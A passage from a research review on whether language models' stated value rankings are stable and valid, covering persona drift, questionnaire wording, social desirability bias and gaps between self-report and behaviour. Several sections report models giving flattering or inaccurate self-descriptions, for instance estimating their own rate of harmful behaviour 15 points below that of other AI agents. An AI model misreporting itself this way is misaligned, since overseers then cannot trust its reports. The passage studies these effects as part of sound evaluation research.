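| Merchant | 1.1, 0.1, −1.2 | 1.1, 0.1, −1.2 | −1.1, −0.1, 1.2 |
| Hermit | 1.0, 0.0, −1.0 | 1.2, 0.2, −1.4 | −1.2, −0.2, 1.4 |

After both jokes and chess, every character puts benevolence first and power last, so ipsative stability is 1. But the order of the characters on benevolence, security and power reverses between jokes and chess, so rank-order stability is −1. The knight, for example, is the most benevolent of the three after jokes and the least benevolent after chess. Between jokes and history, the characters keep their order on every value, so rank-order stability is 1, but each character's own ranking of the values reverses, so ipsative stability is −1.

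No score changes by more than 0.4 between jokes and chess, but the characters are so alike that this is enough to reverse their order.

Ipsative stability is the relevant figure for one model's stated value ranking, while rank-order stability is relevant for comparing personas or models.

### Conversations about something else

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave Schwartz's portraits to GPT-3.5 after short conversations on five everyday topics. The topic significantly changed the scores for all ten values. So did the format of the question, which was a chat message, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction scored lower in C++ than in chat. The opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on music genres changed the scores for every value except power. These tests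 compared average scores, which can shift without changing the order of the values.

The follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), measured the order itself in 21 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families. All of these models are now obsolete, but the method can still be used.

A second copy of the model played a human user and opened with a fixed message on one of five topics. The message asked for a joke, a poem or a grammar check, asked about the Battle of Hastings, or gave the chess move 1. e4. After the two copies had exchanged three messages, the researchers inserted an item from the 40-item portrait questionnaire as the user's next message and took the most probable answer. They asked each item separately after the same conversation. The model had no persona in some runs, and in others it played one of 60 characters from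 Tolkien's Middle-earth, including Gandalf and Sauron, or one of 50 famous people, from Marilyn Monroe to Joseph Stalin.

The table shows two of the most stable models, with figures for people from two long-term studies.

| Respondents | Ipsative stability | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.84 (no persona) | 0.43 (Tolkien), 0.50 (famous people) |
| Qwen-72B | 0.73 (no persona) | 0.24 (Tolkien), 0.46 (famous people) |
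| People, from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The comparison favours the models, as Kovač and colleagues point out. The people grew up by two or eight years between questionnaires, while only the topic of conversation changed for the models. Children and young adults also have less settled values than the well-known fictional characters used as personas. A model that scores below people is therefore clearly unstable, but scoring above them doesn't show human-like stability. Every model scored below both human groups when given personas, and all but four of the 21 did so without one.

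Even the best ipsative result, a rank correlation of 0.84, corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.6 places among ten values, which is enough to reorder the top of a ranking. The study only compared conversations on different topics, so some of that shift may come from the particular sentences in a conversation rather than its topic.

Every model trained to chat or follow instructions had higher ipsative stability than its base version, meaning that the order in which it ranked its values changed less across contexts. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent, but their measure gives indifferent models high scores. Ipsative stability does not, because tiny differences determine how an indifferent model's values are ranked.

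The Tolkien characters also decided how many coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores tended to give more, though the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral. How much each character gave relative to the others also changed with the preceding conversation, and rank-order stability was at most 0.31.

### Longer conversations

As Mixtral's conversations grew longer, rank-order stability with Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, with little change after the 35th. Ipsative stability stayed as high as before.

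The characters becoming more alike would explain these results. To check, Kovač and colleagues obtained a neutral profile from Mixtral with no persona and no conversation. As the conversation got longer, each character's order of values moved closer to that profile. Gandalf and Sauron ended up with similar rankings that stayed stable across topics, and small differences determined which of them scored higher on power.

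High ipsative stability is therefore not evidence that a model is keeping to its role. The drift is mildly encouraging for anyone interested in the model's own ranking, because the model returned to its default profile without being asked to, but this result comes from only one old model.

A model's answers don't always drift back towards its default. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. Scores barely varied between separate conversations, and 30 per cent of the combinations of item and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs. But within a single neutral conversation of nine exchanges, four of five models reported increasingly severe symptoms. Near-perfect test-retest reliability across fresh conversations therefore did not mean that scores would stay stable within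 one.

A low rate of drift can also be misleading, because a measure that starts from the first conversations can't detect a persona whose values were already wrong by then. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared the values of simulated people in their first two conversations with their values over the whole history. By the stricter criterion, only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's personas and 6.4 per cent of Gemma-4-E4B's had drifted. Yet many personas designed to be balanced between survival and self-expression values scored as survival-oriented.

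### Newer models

Flowers Team, the group behind the Tolkien study, has since tested newer open models for its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*. The highest rank-order stability is 0.81, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Within the Llama family, stability rises with size, from 0.02 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.55 for 8 billion and 0.81 for 70 billion. Across families, larger models are not always more stable. Microsoft's phi-4 scores 0.10, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scores 0.66.

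These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Flowers Team created 50 new personas, gave each one a different conversation and added Reddit posts of up to 6,000 tokens as starting points. An easier test is unlikely to explain the improvement, though, since Mixtral, which ranked first in the original study, scores only 0.28 on the leaderboard. The best models now exceed both human figures, but for the reasons above this doesn't make them as stable as people. The leaderboard has no ipsative figures, so it can't show whether a model's own ranking has become more stable. None of its models reaches the usual threshold for fit to Schwartz's grouping of the values. On one common index, the threshold is 0.90 and the best model scores 0.85.

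Rank-order stability can also be calculated with models as the respondents. *GYROval* ranked twenty models on two cultural scales and varied the role each model took in a decision. The overall order was more consistent across roles than chance would produce, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second every time. Models in the middle of the rankings moved by 9 to 14 places. On the scale from sacred to secular values, gpt-oss-120b ranked fourth in one role and eighteenth in another.

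The surrounding conversation can consist of the questionnaire's own earlier questions and answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, asked personality questions one by one in a single conversation, in 250 different orders at temperature 0. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation could increase the variation, mainly in small models. Value questionnaires given in a single conversation may have the same problem.

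### Conversations that bear on the question

A conversation about the topic of a question is different, because it can supply reasons. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. After the debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 per cent. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent after doing its own research on the texts' subjects, so random variation probably explains little of the change after reading.

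Because of these shifts, a ranking taken at the start of a session may no longer describe the model after an hour of argument. The original answers could still have been meaningful, since a person can change their mind after a good argument without being inconsistent. Geng and colleagues didn't use a value questionnaire, so how much a ranking of Schwartz's values would shift is unknown.

### The same choice in different tasks

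Some researchers hoped to avoid the faults of questionnaires by making models choose between two outcomes. This method has no rating scale to misuse, and asking about each pair in both orders shows whether a model favors whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences measured this way persisted when the questions were reworded, translated or preceded by unrelated text, and concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

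*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences also hold when the task changes. The study put about 1.2 million choices to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the five framings, the model made its choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The fifth, "neutral" framing contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

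One experiment compared 15 countries on matters of taste, such as which has "better vibes", and matters of fact, such as life expectancy. The other compared 50 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, including a prevented death in each of seven world regions, sums of money, a nuclear war and the model's own shutdown.

#### Broad order and fine order

The rankings of the 50 outcomes under different framings had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings. Both can be true because, with 50 items, a correlation of 0.96 allows a typical shift of about four places. Nuclear war remained unattractive under every framing, but outcomes close together in the ranking changed places. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two most different framings averaged only 0.71.

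Small shifts in a ranking can matter, depending on which outcomes change places. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none under the other three framings.

#### Exchange rates

The researchers also fitted a utility score to each outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero. The ratio of two scores gives an exchange rate between the outcomes. Suppose outcome A scores 3 in both a news article and a video script, while outcome B scores 1.5 in the article and 0.6 in the script. A ranks above B in both, but it is worth two Bs in the article and five in the script, so the larger rate is 2.5 times the smaller. For the median pair of outcomes in the study, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest.

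That figure comes from the highest and lowest of five rates, so random error inflates it. On average, two framings differed by a factor of 1.55. Reasoning also seems to increase the effect. When Qwen3 had to answer without reasoning first, its median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36.

#### Context against rewording

In the country experiment, Trhlik and colleagues compared changing the task with making smaller changes. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, paraphrasing the prompt in 10 per cent and changing the temperature in 5 per cent. The paraphrases were mild, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one, so the result doesn't show that context matters more than every possible rewording.

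Pairwise choice therefore fixes some faults of questionnaires, but its results still depend on context. The earlier robustness checks could not reveal this dependence because their unrelated text gave the model no task to carry out.

The study used no value questionnaire, so it doesn't show how a ranking from Schwartz's portraits would change inside a news article. It also doesn't show why the choices changed. A model may be choosing what suits the genre or what it expects the user to want. The video script comes close to assigning a persona, because the model must write it in the first person for the user to read aloud.

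Removing the task doesn't solve this, because a bare question is also a context, and an unusual one in practice. Under the neutral framing, the models reasoned formally, in a style resembling a school essay. All five also favoured richer countries more than they did on average across the framings.

### Error or a real property

Kovač and colleagues (2023) argue that using a model always puts it into some perspective, since even the choice of language does so. On this view, there is no context-free ranking for the context to distort. By Schwartz's definition, however, values apply across situations, so if a ranking changes after a chat about chess, the change is an error in measuring whatever general priorities the model has.

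As with differences between languages, the right view depends on whether researchers want to know about one use of the model or about its priorities in general. Either way, they should report the spread across contexts. They first have to separate it from variation between runs. If each context has *n* runs, then

V_observed = V_context + V_runs / n

where V_observed is the variance between the average results for the different contexts. Suppose a researcher measures how far benevolence leads security in many contexts, with ten runs in each. The variance between runs is 0.25 and the observed variance between contexts is 0.0875. The context variance is then 0.0875 − 0.025 = 0.0625, a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If the lead averages 0.3 points and varies roughly normally, security will come first in about 12 per cent of contexts. The researcher can then report that benevolence ranks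 above security in about 88 per cent of contexts.

The percentage depends on which contexts the researcher tests. Five topics like those in the Tolkien study cover little of what people discuss with chatbots, and a model whose value ranking stays stable during jokes and chess may change its ranking during medical advice. A company can sample its own users' conversations and weight each kind by how common it is. For safety, it should also check individual contexts, because an average would barely show a reversal that occurs only in a rare but dangerous task.

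## Whether the answers measure values

A model's stated value ranking could stay the same when the questions are repeated, reworded or moved to a new topic, and still not reflect the model's values. For example, a model that always picks the answer a kind person would pick will rank benevolence near the top every time, even if it is unhelpful in practice. Its benevolence score would be reliable but would lack construct validity, because it would not measure how much the model values benevolence.

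Nearly all newer models rank benevolence and universalism high and power last. Training may have given them these priorities, but a stable, agreeable profile could also have other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has the named values | Its scores match its choices in ordinary tasks, including tasks that don't make the value obvious |
| It recognises what each item tests | Its answers to items for one value become less alike when the wording hides the value |
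| It picks the socially approved answer | Its scores become more flattering when the prompt makes the test obvious, and less so when all the options are equally flattering |
| It agrees with any statement | It agrees with both a statement and its opposite |

These explanations can be true together. Recognition explains why a model answers several power items alike, but not why it rates them all low. The low ratings also require some reason to reject power, such as the model having learned that people disapprove of it. An answer that people approve of can also be accurate. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so a chatbot that rates itself as benevolent may be right.

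### Questionnaires compared with replies to real queries

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two value profiles for each of eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. One profile came from Schwartz's 40- and 21-item portrait questionnaires, given with the answer scale in both directions. The other came from the probabilities the model assigned to prewritten replies to real queries, so it did not depend on the model describing itself. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

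The replies come from *Value Portrait*, which has 104 queries from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column, with five replies to each. People rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item questionnaire. *Value Portrait* tagged a reply with a value if people who scored higher on that value tended to rate the reply as more similar to their own thoughts (a correlation of at least 0.30).

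A model's score for value *v* is

score(*v*) = average over queries of [average of log P(reply | query) over the replies tagged *v*]

where P(reply | query) is the probability of the whole reply. If replies tagged "benevolence" are more probable than replies tagged "power", benevolence ranks higher.

| Rankings compared | Average correlation | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
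| 40-item questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.72 |
| 21-item questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.64 |

A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004), but the two questionnaires share many portraits, which makes their results more likely to agree.

Despite the low averages, the rankings show some agreement at the top. In the published scores, benevolence has the highest reply score in seven of the eight models and the second highest in the other. The bottom changes more. Power came last on the 40-item questionnaire in seven models, but by reply probability it ranked last in none and third in two.

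#### Whether reply probability is a fair standard

The probability of a fixed reply is an imperfect measure of how a model behaves. The model might never write that reply. Length also lowers a reply's probability, whatever the reply recommends, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Values with shorter replies therefore score higher.

Song and colleagues answer that fixed replies let researchers use human data to establish how the replies relate to each value, while labelling a model's free text is error-prone. To check whether the prewritten replies were plausible, they had each model write ten replies to each query, then ranked these and the five prewritten ones by probability. The most probable prewritten reply had a median rank of fourth. For the two Gemma models, however, the median was eleventh, so all ten of the model's own replies were typically more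 probable than any prewritten one.

The researchers then replaced the total log probability with the average per token, which reduces the effect of length. The questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly better than with the replies, but the correlation between the 40-item questionnaire and the replies fell from 0.31 to −0.04, and a measure that gives more weight to the top ranks fell from 0.81 to 0.55. Benevolence may therefore rank high partly because of short replies.

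The tags also add noise, because some correlations arise by chance. With about 46 raters per reply, a reply and a value that are unrelated to each other will reach a correlation of 0.30 about 2 per cent of the time. The dataset has 5,200 reply–value pairs, so chance alone could produce about 110 tags. Song and colleagues used 286 tags, so as many as two in five could be spurious.

The study therefore gives good evidence that the questionnaires don't predict which of these replies a model assigns a higher probability. It gives weaker evidence about what the models would write without a fixed set of replies, and the researchers place their measure between a questionnaire and free writing.

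#### Consistency and recognition

High internal consistency is often taken as a sign that a model has stable values. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure explained on average 53 per cent of the variance in a model's answers, compared with 23 per cent when the researchers assigned items to values at random. It explained about 4 per cent of the variance in the reply probabilities, which was no better than chance.

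Song and colleagues suspected that the models were consistent because the portraits make their subject obvious. They asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given value and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if the model finds every match and reports no false ones. The average was 0.69 for the 40-item questionnaire and 0.09 for the *Value Portrait* replies. The second score is low partly by design, since a reply gets its tag from a correlation and may not be visibly about the value.

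Rewriting the portraits is a more direct test. For instance, someone who wants secure surroundings became someone who double-checks the locks before bed. The share of variance explained by the value fell from 53 to 43 per cent, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). When a personality questionnaire was rewritten in the same way, the corresponding share fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and it fell in all eight models.

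The result for values may be weaker because recognition matters less for them, or because the rewriting didn't hide the subject well enough. Models still recognised the rewritten portraits nearly as well as the originals (an F1 of 0.63, down from 0.70). The value rankings from the two sets correlated at 0.72, so the rewriting changed the ranking about as much as switching between Schwartz's two forms did.

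A comparison of four models before and after their training as assistants supports the recognition account. Training raised the share of variance explained by the value from 42 to 61 per cent with the original portraits, but the share stayed at 45 per cent with the rewritten ones. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but one would expect this pattern if training teaches models how an assistant should answer a question that is obviously about benevolence.

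#### Personas and people

Seven of the models also answered as people of a given gender, age group, political orientation or level of education. Song and colleagues compared the resulting changes with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity (1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions). The average similarity was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. Relative to the spread of the profile, the changes on both questionnaires were at least three times as large as the differences between real groups.

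The male and female personas probably changed the reply probabilities in much the same way, although the researchers describe the shifts in the replies as incoherent. Men and women differ from their joint average in opposite directions, and the similarity was −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one. Left- and right-wing personas show the same pattern. Any persona may make some replies more probable, for example by making the model write less like an assistant.

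These results count against the questionnaires only if people's answers to them are related to the replies. Song and colleagues therefore worked out the tags from four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. People identified more with replies whose tags matched their own questionnaire profile. The effect was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was tiny, with a partial correlation of 0.06. People's ratings of the replies also grouped by value somewhat more than they would by chance, while the models' probabilities did not.

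The comparison between people and models is uneven because the people rated replies, while the models only supplied probabilities. Having the same eight models rate the replies would show how much of the gap comes from changing the items and how much from changing the task.

### Socially approved answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to present oneself in a way that others will approve of. Psychologists look for it with statements that sound too good to be true. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of someone who is always willing to admit a mistake. A chatbot's response to that statement is hard to interpret, because the chatbot may in fact admit a mistake whenever a user points one out.

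The best evidence on models comes from personality tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item test of the Big Five traits (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism) to now-obsolete models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. When the number of questions per prompt rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the socially desirable end of every trait, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale.

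Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to the models recognising the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once, even when the prompt contained only one question. The model was therefore unlikely to be just keeping its answers consistent with one another.

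If value questionnaires work the same way, a model may look more benevolent when it receives all 57 portraits at once than when it receives them one at a time. Salecha and colleagues expect the bias in other tests as well known as the Big Five, but they didn't test value questionnaires.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured the bias by giving nine models the same personality test with two instructions, to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. Each model played 50 personas with known traits. The size of the bias on a trait is

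*d* = (average change in score) / (standard deviation of the changes)

with the sign set so that a positive value means a more flattering score. An average change of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives *d* = 2. On rating scales, the bias was consistently large. This measure can still miss some of it, because a model that flatters itself even when told to be honest has less room to change.

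The remedy was to make the models choose between two almost equally desirable statements about different traits. This greatly reduced the bias and largely preserved the personas' intended traits. The same method could work for values if researchers wrote portraits of power and benevolence that people approve of equally. If a model still preferred benevolence, something other than approval would explain the choice. But a portrait that made power that attractive might end up describing another value, such as responsibility for others.

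### Agreement and factor structure

Researchers usually check for a habit of agreeing by reversing items. Salecha and colleagues found that reversing every personality item cut GPT-4's shift from about 1.2 to 0.54 standard deviations, so a habit of agreeing may explain some of the shift, but not all of it.

Schwartz's portraits all describe someone who holds the value, so there are no reversed items. A tendency to agree therefore raises all ten values and can't by itself put benevolence above power, though it can create ties at the top of the scale. In Song and colleagues' data, Qwen3-30B gave the maximum score to five values, including achievement and hedonism. Qwen2.5-7B tended to disagree and gave no value more than 2.67 out of 6.

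A Q-sort makes respondents sort statements into a limited number of places, so they can't agree with everything. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) applies this method to moral statements, ranked from −4 to +4, and compares models' sorts with the main patterns in people's sorts. Sorting doesn't remove social desirability bias, because a model can still put the most approved statements at the top.

A questionnaire's factor structure is the pattern of correlations between its items. If a test measures five traits, items for the same trait should correlate more with each other than with the rest. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models' answers to personality tests often lack this pattern, even when internal consistency is high, and show a pervasive tendency to agree with the items.

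High consistency and a failed structure are compatible. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, the usual measure of consistency is

α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Four items that correlate with each other at 0.5 give an α of 0.80. If every pair of items in the questionnaire correlates at 0.5, any four items will reach 0.80, whether or not they measure the same trait.

There is less evidence on values, and it is more mixed. Rozen and colleagues found that models reproduced Schwartz's circle of values well when the prompt named a value, but poorly when given plain instructions.

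Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires to look for a structure common to the tests. Most of the questionnaires covered personality, emotion and thinking styles, and some covered values. A single dimension explained 47.1 per cent of the differences between models. Models at one end more readily attributed feelings and bodily sensations to themselves, while models at the other end more readily endorsed socially desirable statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were far apart, although the same company makes both.

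Two models can therefore differ on a value questionnaire because one of them denies having experiences. This could easily affect the hedonism score, since the portraits for that value are about enjoyment. But Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to a single score, which discards the order of the values, so their result applies more to comparisons between models than to one model's ranking.

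### Instruments built for models

If the problem is that the questions were written for people, better questions might solve it. Researchers have tried replacing the items, the list of values and the traits being measured.

#### New items for Schwartz's values

*Value Portrait* keeps Schwartz's ten values but replaces his portraits with replies to real queries. In a first attempt, GPT-4o wrote replies meant to express a chosen value, but only 11.25 per cent of them did. The paper also tested samples from two older datasets in which annotators or models had labelled the values in a text. Only 5 per cent of the labels in one sample and 10 per cent in the other matched the values of the people who identified with the text. Such labels are evidently a poor guide to who will agree with a text.

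When 44 models rated the replies, internal consistency ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. These figures pool different models, as Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' do, so they are weak evidence about any one model. The instrument still depends on self-description, because models rate how similar a reply is to their "own thoughts".

One result raises doubts about what the scores mean in a model. When a prompt told GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 points, while its security score rose by 1.08. The creators conclude that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence well. It is at least as plausible that the tags, which come from correlations in people, don't apply to models, or that the benevolence score was already too high to rise much.

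#### A new list of values

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, replaced Schwartz's list as well. They assumed that a group's important values appear in its language. They used one model to extract value-laden statements from a large collection of model-written text, and another to name the value behind each statement. After removing near-duplicate values, they scored the free-text answers of 33 models, each under 21 prompts, and looked for values whose scores rose and fell together. They arrived at five broad factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

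The five factors fitted the models' answers better than Schwartz's values did, and better predicted which of two models would score higher on a safety benchmark. Scoring free text also avoids asking a model to rate itself. But the 693 "respondents" are really 33 models, each given 21 prompts that told it which values to emphasise, so some of the structure may come from how models respond to such instructions. Models also did the extracting, naming and scoring, so the same misreadings could affect all three steps.

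#### New traits

Contreras wrote 300 items about observable chatbot behavior, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, rather than values. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The instrument is excellent by the usual internal standards, with a consistency of at least 0.93 for every factor and almost the same structure in both halves of the data.

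The models then replied to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. People rated a sample of the replies on the same five traits, and three other models rated every reply. The table shows how the three kinds of score correlated across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
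| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Human and model raters mostly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions were a very poor guide to their behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Even the result for verbosity is uncertain with only 25 models, and models that described themselves as wordier hardly wrote more words (a correlation of 0.12).

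This makes it hard to blame only the human origin of the questions. The instrument covers behaviours rather than values, so it doesn't test Schwartz's ranking. But if a model can't accurately report whether it adds disclaimers, there is little reason to trust its report on something as abstract as universalism. Jung and colleagues had already found that models with less prejudiced questionnaire scores tended to show more prejudice in their behaviour.

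The study also suggests that using one model to check another's self-description can be misleading. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model ratings but only at 0.18 with human ratings of the same kind of replies. A researcher who used only model raters would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

### Whether the description is about the model at all

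Blandfort and Pawar found that asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well as asking it about itself. Their further controls make it unlikely that poor wording was masking real self-knowledge. When twelve models saw the exact test questions, the average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (a correlation of 0.35 against 0.24). Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27).

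One version of the question presented the choice as a conflict between the model's stated values, and its predictions correlated with behaviour at only 0.09. The newest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was a more flattering answer. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

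These results suggest a simple control for value questionnaires. A researcher could ask the model how much each portrait is like a capable AI assistant in general, and compare that ranking with the one it gives when asked about "you". If the two are the same, the questionnaire has probably measured the model's idea of an AI assistant. That idea might still describe the model correctly, for example if all assistants really do favour benevolence over power, but it can't show how one model differs from the others.

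### The case for human questionnaires

Schwartz's questionnaires have advantages that the newer instruments lack, and some of these don't depend on models having values. One is that Schwartz's theory predicts in advance that benevolence should go with universalism and against power, so a researcher can see when a set of answers doesn't fit the pattern expected of values. Contreras and Ye et al. derived their factors from models' answers, so there is no comparable body of theory and human evidence to check those factors against.

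Another advantage is that tens of thousands of people have answered the portraits, so researchers can tell whether a model gives security more or less weight than most people do. They can also use the shared items to compare how stated values relate to choices in people and in models. *Knowing But Not Doing* gave human participants the 40-item questionnaire followed by 120 everyday scenarios, which provides a human standard for how closely choices should match stated values. Yehudai and colleagues could compare the link between values and charitable giving in models and people because both had answered the same questionnaires.

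The new instruments still depend on the old ones. *Value Portrait* defines a benevolent reply as one that people with high benevolence scores on Schwartz's questionnaire identify with, so its labels are valid only if that questionnaire measures values in people.

The comparison between people and models is the weak point, because human norms are useful only if a given score means the same thing in both, and the evidence from recognition, approval and self-description suggests that it often doesn't. A model that scores a point above the human median on universalism has answered differently from most people, which matters if its users will hear the same answers. To find out whether it values universalism more than most people do, a researcher has to look at what it chooses when acting on universalism means giving up something else.

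## The stated ranking as the baseline for measuring a value-action gap

Researchers measure a value-action gap by comparing two value profiles of the same model, one from what it states and one from what it chooses or writes. The stated profile is the baseline, so any error in it changes the apparent size of the gap. If a model's stated ranking depends on the wording of the questionnaire, the model may seem to act on its values under one wording and against them under another.

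Four recent studies report gaps of this kind, but they asked models to state quite different things. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly.

### Agreement with 56 values in 132 settings

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined twelve countries with eleven topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 settings. In each setting, they asked models about 56 individual values from Schwartz's theory, including equality, wealth and loyalty. A typical prompt told the model to suppose it was from the United States and to consider the value in the context of politics.

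The researchers used eight prompts for each value and setting. Some, modelled on Schwartz's value survey, asked how strongly the model agreed with the value. Others, modelled on his portrait questionnaire, asked how much the model resembled a person who held it. The researchers averaged the eight answers, which ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and reduced the average to "agree" or "disagree". The model then chose between two descriptions of behaviour, one supporting the value and one opposing it.

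The model answers as a resident of some country, so this baseline does not rank the model's own values. Reducing the averages to two categories also discards most of the order. If the cut is at the midpoint of a four-point scale, averages of 1.0 and 2.4 both become "agree", while 2.4 and 2.6 fall into different categories.

Shen and colleagues measured agreement between statements and actions with an F1 score. The averages ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, which sounds like a very large gap. Yet statement and action differed in only 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 comparisons per model. Both can be true because of how F1 works here:

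F1 = 2*d* / (2*d* + *m*)

where *d* is the number of comparisons in which the model both disagrees with the value and picks the opposing action, and *m* is the number of mismatches. Comparisons in which the model agrees with a value and acts on it don't appear in the formula, although they are by far the most common.

GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches, so an F1 of 0.56 implies that *d* is about 740. That leaves about 5,500 comparisons in which it agreed with the value and picked the supporting action. If F1 counted those instead of the shared disagreements, GPT-4o-mini would score about 0.91 and GPT-3.5 about 0.89. These scores would be too high, because when a model agrees with nearly everything, its actions will often match its stated values by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5.

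In nearly all of GPT-3.5's mismatches (1,385), the model disagreed with a value but then picked the action that supported it. It agreed with a value and then picked the opposing action in only 36. It may simply have avoided the opposing actions because they can sound unpleasant. In one example, the action opposing loyalty was to criticise members of one's religious group in public.

Errors in the labels could also produce mismatches. People from nine of the countries checked 90 of the actions, and a majority judged that 88 per cent correctly expressed the intended stance. Other labels are defensible but broad. In a setting about work in India, a model disagreed with "social power" and then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a gap, although a manager who dislikes dominating people would also do these things.

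### Portraits against everyday dilemmas

The baseline in *Knowing But Not Doing* is much closer to the usual stated value ranking. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, answered Schwartz's 40-item portrait questionnaire. Each model answered ten times under each of five prompts, with the items in a new random order each time. The researchers averaged each model's 50 results and centred the scores.

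The action measure used 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. The models read each request and answered five questions about it. Every question offered four actions, each written to express a different value. A value's score was the share of questions in which the model chose the action expressing it, minus the 10 per cent expected by chance.

The correlation between the two profiles was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who completed a shorter version. The human figure appears to compare group averages. If so, it doesn't show how well each person's choices matched their own ratings.

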